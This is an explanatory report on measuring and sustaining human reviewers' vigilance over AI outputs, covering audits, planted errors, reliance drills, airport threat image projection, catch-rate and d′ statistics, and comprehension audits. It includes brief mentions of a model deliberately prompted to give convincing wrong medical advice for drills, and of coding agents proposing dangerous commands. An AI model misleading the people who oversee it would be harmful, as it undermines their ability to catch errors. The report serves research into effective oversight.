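Audits are the most expensive of the four safeguards over a year, and they produce evidence slowly. At 100 audits a month, the company needs three months without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%. By the earlier calculation, it would need about ten months to have a good chance of noticing that a 1% error rate had doubled, though it would notice a large increase in errors much sooner. It is uncertain whether audits also make the ordinary reviewers more careful. Reviewers who know that someone else may check their work could try harder to avoid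 embarrassment, or relax because they are no longer the last safeguard.

An old model's record is weak evidence about a new one, so it makes sense to check more after an update. Checking 300 invoices would be enough to reveal a serious problem. If the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, a reviewer who caught every error would expect to find 15 instead of three. A rise to 2% would produce about six, too few to rule out chance.

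The time required depends on how often the supplier updates the model. Monthly updates would take the company 120 hours a year. If most updates are harmless, each round of scrutiny also gives reviewers another error-free run, and they may come to treat it as a formality. The safeguard doesn't help if the supplier changes the model unannounced, or if the invoices change while the model stays the same.

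Requiring a minimum catch rate is the only one of the four safeguards that directly tests whether the human reviewers are working as intended. The company would give the system more freedom only after reviewers had caught, for example, 80% of a set of errors planted to test them. The planted errors should include the kinds expected at the next stage, because a reviewer who is good at catching typing mistakes may not know enough about exchange rates to catch errors in them.

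Such a condition can cause long delays if the test is small. If a company plants only 14 errors, a reviewer would have to catch all of them to show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 80% of errors. A reviewer who really catches 90% of errors would do this only 23% of the time. Managers might then repeat the test until the reviewer passes, which would make a pass almost meaningless.

If a company can adopt only one safeguard, random audits seem the best choice. They give a fair estimate of the error rate even if the ordinary reviewers have stopped paying attention, and they don't require anyone to guess in advance which cases are hard. Including some hard cases early takes little extra effort and would help most with the problem that staged deployment creates.

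### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, mentions automation bias by name. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or override its output, and stop it. The invoice system and most coding agents would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

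As passed in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company therefore needs to check whether a postponement covers its own system.

Article 14's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is modest. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could be wrong, and the drivers in Victor's study were told in advance about objects in the lane, yet many in both groups relied on the automation when it failed. Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it does not set a minimum catch rate or specify how often their work should be audited. A provider could clearly warn overseers about automation bias without knowing how many errors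 they would catch.

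## Planting deliberate errors to keep reviewers alert

An organisation can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewers notice. Planting might also make reviewers more watchful, since it breaks up the long error-free runs that seem to reduce vigilance. There is much stronger evidence that planted errors can measure how well reviewers catch errors than that they help reviewers catch more.

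### Why people miss rare targets

The case for planting errors comes mostly from research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other items, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found this prevalence effect in trained searchers too, including radiologists and airport screeners. The developer with three dangerous commands in 300 is also looking for targets that appear 1% of the time.

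People's chance of spotting a target seems to depend on how often that kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but laboratory searches for two kinds of target show the same pattern. A reviewer who often finds typing mistakes in an AI system's invoices could therefore overlook its occasional currency errors.

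Researchers have several explanations for the prevalence effect. People may need stronger evidence before they report a rare target, or they may stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds wander more often when there is little to find.

Many attempts to reduce the effect have failed. In experiments listed by Becker and colleagues, neither forcing people to wait before answering nor showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at reduced the effect. Filming people while they searched improved their overall detection but did not close the gap between rare and common targets. Having two people search the same image helped in one study but not in another.

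Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present, did remove the prevalence effect. But with this method, people would pick a suspect in every image, including the vast majority with no target. When other researchers asked people to pick a suspect and then decide whether it was a target, the effect came back in the second decision. A company that asks reviewers to name the most doubtful part of each AI output might have the same problem, since the reviewers would still have to decide whether that part was wrong.

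### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe's group had more success with short periods in which targets were common. *Curing the Prevalence Effect in Visual Search* (2010), a conference abstract, describes two experiments in which people looked for guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays. In the first, brief bursts of frequent targets interrupted long periods of rare ones. This did not work because people became readier to report a target during each burst but went back to their old standard just as quickly afterwards.

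In the second experiment, people received feedback on their answers only during bursts of 40 images. They missed 21% of rare targets, compared with 45% without the bursts and 18% when targets were common. This is probably because, without feedback between bursts, they had less evidence that targets had become rare again. Reviewers of AI outputs are often in a similar position, because nobody tells them about the silent errors they have missed.

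The abstract attributes the prevalence effect to a shift in the criterion, not a loss of sensitivity. On this account, the bursts made people readier to say "weapon" without helping them see weapons better, which should also produce more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the seven remedies Wolfe's team tried, only the bursts with feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and that they also increased false alarms.

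Suppose a screener with a sensitivity, *d′*, of 2 checks 1,000 bags, of which 20 contain a weapon. If the screener misses 45% of the weapons, they find 11 and stop about 30 harmless bags. If they loosen their criterion enough to miss only 21%, they find about 16 weapons but stop about 114 harmless bags. At an airport, finding five more weapons is well worth 84 more searches, but a reviewer of meeting summaries might reasonably choose to miss a few errors rather than raise so many false alarms.

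Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also work when they are scattered through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, of which 10% contained a T. They did the task once on its own and once with 50 extra displays that gave feedback. Half the students saw the extra displays in one block halfway through. The rest saw them scattered among the ordinary displays, and all of these scattered displays contained a T. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays, with no significant difference between them.

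False alarms did not increase, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign of better sensitivity. This is weak evidence, because the students made hardly any false alarms to begin with. In a later experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%. If the false alarm rate started at 1%, a looser criterion could produce that improvement while raising the rate to only about 1.6%, an increase that would be easy to miss. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they could not calculate the usual measures of sensitivity and criterion from so few false alarms.

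Their eye-tracking experiment is more informative. It had two targets, T and O, and 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. Planting targets reduced the share of targets that people missed because they never looked at them, from 17.8% to 12.5%. People looked first at items that resembled the target planted more often, but they did not look at more items. Planting did not significantly change how often people looked straight at a target and failed to recognise it.

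Most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in Manzey's first experiment had opened every reading they needed, so directing their attention better might not have prevented the mistake. If the same is true of AI oversight, planted errors may help reviewers who look in the wrong place more than those who look in the right place but miss the error.

### Fictional weapons at airports

Airports have planted fake targets in baggage screeners' real work for years. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe the system, which many countries require. Software merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. When screeners report the weapon, they immediately learn that it was fictional. The system records every hit and miss. At many airports, European Union rules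 require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

How often a screener sees a fictional weapon depends on the airport's settings. In the images that Riz à Porta and colleagues sampled from one European airport, each fictional item had appeared an average of about 376 times in a year, so a regular screener might come to recognise some of them.

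Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the fictional weapons. When 51 screeners rated how realistic 600 of the images were, they found 34% unrealistic because the weapon seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. They found 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

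Unrealistic images can make screeners look better than they are. If the screeners caught 88% of weapons overall and every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of a bad image instead of weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners, which is hard to reconcile with hit rates of 80% to 90% on fictional weapons. These figures come from different screeners and threats, so they are not directly comparable, but they are a good reason not to treat a hit rate on fictional weapons as the hit rate on real ones.

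Airports cannot directly measure whether the system improves the detection of real threats, because real threats are too rare. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as training or staffing. Screeners also said that the system made the work more engaging, which would help if mind wandering causes many misses. Performance data from the system are classified in the United States, so outsiders cannot easily check which settings work best.

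In medical screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding catch trials, cases planted to test the reader, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. The comparison does not show whether planted cases would help someone working alone, as most developers do when they review an agent's commands.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for people who use AI. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's advice worse and checks whether the user follows it. The paper's main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients' emails.

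1. The organisation decides what kind of error to plant. It should be hard enough to test the user and serious enough to matter, such as a small medical inaccuracy that could affect a patient's health.
2. It assesses the risk. A surprise test during normal work is more realistic than an exercise, but also more dangerous. Most of these emails are not urgent, the software can block sending during a drill, and doctors can suspend drills if a patient needs a quick reply.
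3. It runs the drill. The AI system puts an error into about one email in 1,000, and the organisation flags any doctor who tries to send it.
4. It looks for harm. Investigators correct any bad advice that was followed, and check whether staff have become anxious, too sceptical of the AI, or inclined to use unmonitored AI tools instead.
5. It responds to over-reliance, starting with a simple warning. Repeated failures might lead to a course, and widespread ones to a change in how people use the AI system, or to its removal.

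An organisation can write the errors by hand or instruct a language model to produce them. Hunter and colleagues told a small OpenAI model to give a convincing wrong answer to a medical question. The model attributed a heart sound to a narrowed valve, when the correct cause was a hole between two chambers of the heart. Generating errors automatically takes little effort, but somebody still has to confirm that each one is wrong and that the model has not added others.

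Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A missed error does not by itself show over-reliance, because a doctor who does not know the right dose would miss a wrong one with or without AI. To tell ignorance from over-reliance, the organisation would also have to test doctors on similar questions without AI.

The suggested rate is also too low to assess individuals. A doctor who handles 50 emails a day would see a planted error about once a month. A doctor who catches 90% of errors has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the first five planted errors, so flagging doctors after a single miss would flag many careful ones.

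Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of the method but did not run it. About 150 medical students would answer difficult multiple-choice questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and a drill. Students in the drill group would get one or two deliberately wrong suggestions and then learn how they had done. The researchers would then check whether these students followed bad advice less often, and whether their total scores rose or fell. Adding a fourth group that saw the same wrong suggestions without feedback would separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the feedback. This matters because Wolfe's bursts worked only after the feedback changed.

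Anthropic's experiment with a single dangerous command was in effect a reliance drill, but it could not show whether a drill makes people more careful afterwards. *Trust in automation and the consequences of reliance on monitoring checks* (Cotter, 2023) reports mixed findings on checks meant to keep people's attention on an automated system.

### What a catch rate can show

Suppose a company plants 60 errors in the outputs a reviewer checks, and the reviewer catches 48. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. If one output in 50 contains a planted error, 60 errors require 3,000 outputs, or ten weeks of work for the developer who reviews 300 prompts a week. If the developer then caught 42 of the next 60, the fall from 80% to 70% would be too small to distinguish from chance. A company can get results sooner by combining several reviewers' scores, but it might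 then miss a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the reviewer found 24 real errors in those 3,000 outputs and catches 80% of errors, there were probably about 30 in total, of which the reviewer missed six. With a catch rate of 88%, the reviewer would have missed about three, and with 68%, about 11. The estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewer catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, there were about 60 real errors and the reviewer missed 36.

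Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting errors where natural ones are too rare to test people with, but they also warn that the results apply only to the kinds of error an organisation has planted. For reviewers of AI-written research, they suggest planting sign errors, unsuitable statistical tests, and test data that has leaked into the training data.

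They also insist on counting false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Their measure is sensitivity, which they calculate as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors and queries 5% of correct outputs has a *d′* of about 2.5. One who catches the same share but queries 30% of correct outputs has a *d′* of about 1.4, and is much worse at telling good outputs from bad. A company that rewarded people for their catch rate alone would treat the two as equals, and would encourage the first to behave like the second.

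Such a test needs outputs that someone has confirmed are correct as well as planted errors. With 100 of each, the standard error of *d′* in Gan and Gan's example is about 0.25, so the true value could be half a point higher or lower. With 400 correct outputs, the standard error falls to 0.16. Even the larger test is better at finding reviewers who are far below a standard than at tracking a slow decline from month to month.

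Automated checks complicate the measurement because they can block planted errors before a person sees them. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test. At that rate, a company would need to plant about 545 similar commands to get 60 in front of a person. It makes more sense to plant errors after the check, and to choose the kinds that the check tends to miss.

Gan and Gan argue that organisations should also test reviewers with the checker switched off. In their simulation, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. Practice for reviewers then seems hardly worthwhile, so they lose their skill, and the organisation detects only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker keeps its reviewers in practice and detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails.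 These figures come from a model with assumed costs, not from measurements, but they show how a high detection rate in normal conditions could hide a weak human safeguard.

An organisation also needs time to respond to a bad result. Suppose reviewers lose a tenth of their skill each month without practice, and new training takes four months to have any effect. Gan and Gan calculate that reviewers must then start with about 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until the training works. A company that starts retraining reviewers only after they fall below the minimum will have a period of inadequate review.

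### How many errors to plant, and when

A higher rate of planted errors gives a faster measurement but takes more of the reviewers' time and changes what they see. The table assumes that 1% of the real outputs are wrong and that a reviewer sees 300 outputs a week.

| Planted errors | Outputs needed for 60 | Weeks needed | Share of all outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1,200 | 4 | 6.0% |
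| 1 in 50 | 3,000 | 10 | 3.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | 200 | 1.1% |

The experiments that improved detection used rates far higher than one in 50. Becker and colleagues planted one display in six in their first experiment, which raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. Wolfe's group used bursts in which targets were about as common as non-targets. A rate of one in 50 should be enough to measure a catch rate over a few months, but these experiments do not show that it would make reviewers more alert.

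More alertness can also do harm. For example, a reviewer might have a *d′* of 2 and consider a missed error 30 times as bad as a false alarm. When 1% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer using the best criterion catches about 66% of errors and queries 5.5% of correct outputs. Planting one error in 50 outputs triples the share of wrong outputs, and a reviewer who adjusts to this will catch 83% of errors and query 15% of correct outputs. Over 3,000 outputs, the reviewer catches about five more real errors but raises 270 more false alarms. At the reviewer's 30-to-1 weighting, catching five more errors justifies only 150 more false alarms, so the planted errors do more harm than good.

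This happens because the reviewer already had the best criterion for the real error rate. Planting errors can help reviewers who underestimate that rate, have stopped checking properly, or let their attention drift. The studies of coding agents suggest many reviewers fit this description. But a company should measure false alarms before and after it starts planting errors, to make sure it isn't just causing careful reviewers to flag correct work.

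Planting errors only at the start is unlikely to keep reviewers alert. One early failure kept Manzey's students checking slightly more for two hours, but among Dissanayake's participants the effect of a visible failure may have vanished after a single success. In Wolfe's first experiment, people lost their extra readiness almost as soon as targets became rare again. Early errors also don't test vigilance later on, when it is most likely to have fallen. A test at the start of each session would have missed the later fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers.

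Planted errors therefore have to recur at unpredictable times. If every fiftieth output contains one, reviewers may notice and relax for the next 49. If each output has a one-in-50 chance of containing one, reviewers can't predict the next, but about three out of 60 gaps will last more than 150 outputs. A company can use these long gaps to test whether vigilance declines, by comparing the catch rate after them with the rate after short gaps.

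Wolfe's group suggests separating practice from real work. A company could give each reviewer 40 practice outputs a week, half of them wrong, and show the right answer after each one. At two minutes per output, this takes 80 minutes. Separate practice is safer than planting errors in live work and supplies far more errors, but reviewers know they are practising, so their scores will probably overstate how well they perform in real work. Regular practice and a few unannounced errors in the live queue would serve different purposes, so a company with the resources for both should probably use both.

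Realism matters most for the unannounced errors. Reviewers could learn to spot a planted payment amount if it has the wrong number of decimal places or appears in a slightly different format. Errors that full audits have found in the system's earlier work are a good source because the system actually made them, though they leave out any that the auditors missed.

Feedback seems helpful but may not be essential. In the last experiment by Becker and colleagues, 81 students looked for two kinds of target, one planted four times as often as the other. Planting improved detection of both kinds when students got feedback, but only of the more often planted kind when they didn't. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so this is only suggestive. But without feedback, people missed about 30% of planted targets, and reviewers can hardly learn that errors are common from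 planted errors they never notice.

### Objections to planting errors

The most serious objection is that a planted error might cause the harm the reviewer is there to prevent. At an 80% catch rate, 12 of 60 planted errors get past the reviewer. Airports avoid this because the planted gun is only an image on the screen. For AI outputs, the software has to hold every planted item until it has restored the original, whatever the reviewer decides. The reviewer must then check the original too, since they haven't seen it yet. A coding tool could show a planted command without being able to run it, but a wrong figure in a shared report is harder to contain once a colleague has read it.

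Some work is too dangerous for live tests. Hunter and colleagues give the example of nuclear command and control, where an AI system should never deliberately mislead its user, and recommend a separate training environment. Gan and Gan describe a somewhat similar practice in nuclear power, where US rules require reactor operators to pass an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

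A second risk is that reviewers learn to find only the kind of error that the company plants. The evidence for this is fairly strong. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of two targets, people became better at finding that one but not the other. Participants in the training experiments likewise became more careful mainly about the kind of failure they had encountered. But Becker and colleagues chose targets that shared no features, and they suggest that varied examples from one category, such as guns, knives and bombs, might help people find other weapons. A company can plant many kinds of error and change them often. It could also reserve one kind for occasional tests without feedback, to see whether reviewers are getting better at finding errors they have not practised on.

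Planted errors could also make people distrust a good system. A reviewer who sees 60 planted errors and 30 real ones in 3,000 outputs, and cannot tell them apart, will think the system is wrong three times as often as it is. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted should correct the estimate. It need not make them less alert, because a reviewer can believe that the system is reliable and still expect errors in the queue. It is uncertain whether people hold both beliefs in practice. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing sessions to explain that the AI makes mistakes but also detects things that people overlook.

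Finally, people may resent being tricked. Hunter and colleagues compare reliance drills with simulated phishing, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them. Large companies often run these tests themselves, and smaller ones hire specialists who report on the results. This shows that employers will pay for unannounced tests, but not that the tests make employees more careful. Scam emails also come from outsiders, so an employee can distrust any unexpected message without losing much, whereas a reviewer who distrusts every AI output loses most of the benefit of the system.

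Whether reviewers resent planted errors probably depends on what happens to those who miss them. A company can announce that it plants errors without saying when, as airports do, and use early results for training instead of performance reviews. Airport screeners reportedly found their work more engaging under such a system, even though it could take them off the job, which suggests that resentment is avoidable. It would be much harder to avoid if managers punished individuals for one or two misses, which are too few to judge someone's performance.

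### Questioning reviewers about their work

Another way to test human oversight is to ask people to explain what they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes this for companies that use AI to develop AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and studies it. The people responsible then explain to the auditor, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, how the work was designed, what the software does and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditor tries to establish what they understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since.

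The team passes if, for each important aspect of the work, at least one person can answer questions about it. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap, and repeated failures have wider consequences. The proposal rules out disciplining the people questioned, which should reduce resentment and the temptation to bluff.

These audits involve no deception, and no planted error can end up in a product. They also need fewer cases to reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. With two auditors and three team members in each meeting, 17 audits would take about 128 hours of staff time, not counting preparation.

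However, a reviewer can understand a piece of work without noticing what is wrong with it. A developer could correctly explain how a billing program should treat refunds and still have approved code that ignores them. Audits also do not produce a catch rate, so they cannot be used to estimate how many errors got through. They suit large pieces of work that someone has had time to understand, but not permission prompts that take a second to answer.

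Audits might make people more careful even with work that is never audited. The proposal cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, as a reason to expect a similar effect from comprehension audits. That seems plausible for people who have a realistic chance of being audited, but an employee who is audited once every few years may not think about it much.

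Planted errors could also be more useful if someone questioned the reviewers who missed them. A recorded miss shows that a reviewer approved a wrong output, but not why. Asking the reviewer immediately afterwards what the evidence showed, as Manzey's group did with its students, may reveal whether the reviewer skipped the evidence, looked at it without taking it in, or did not know enough to recognise the error. A reviewer who skipped the evidence may need fewer competing tasks, while one who did not know enough needs training.
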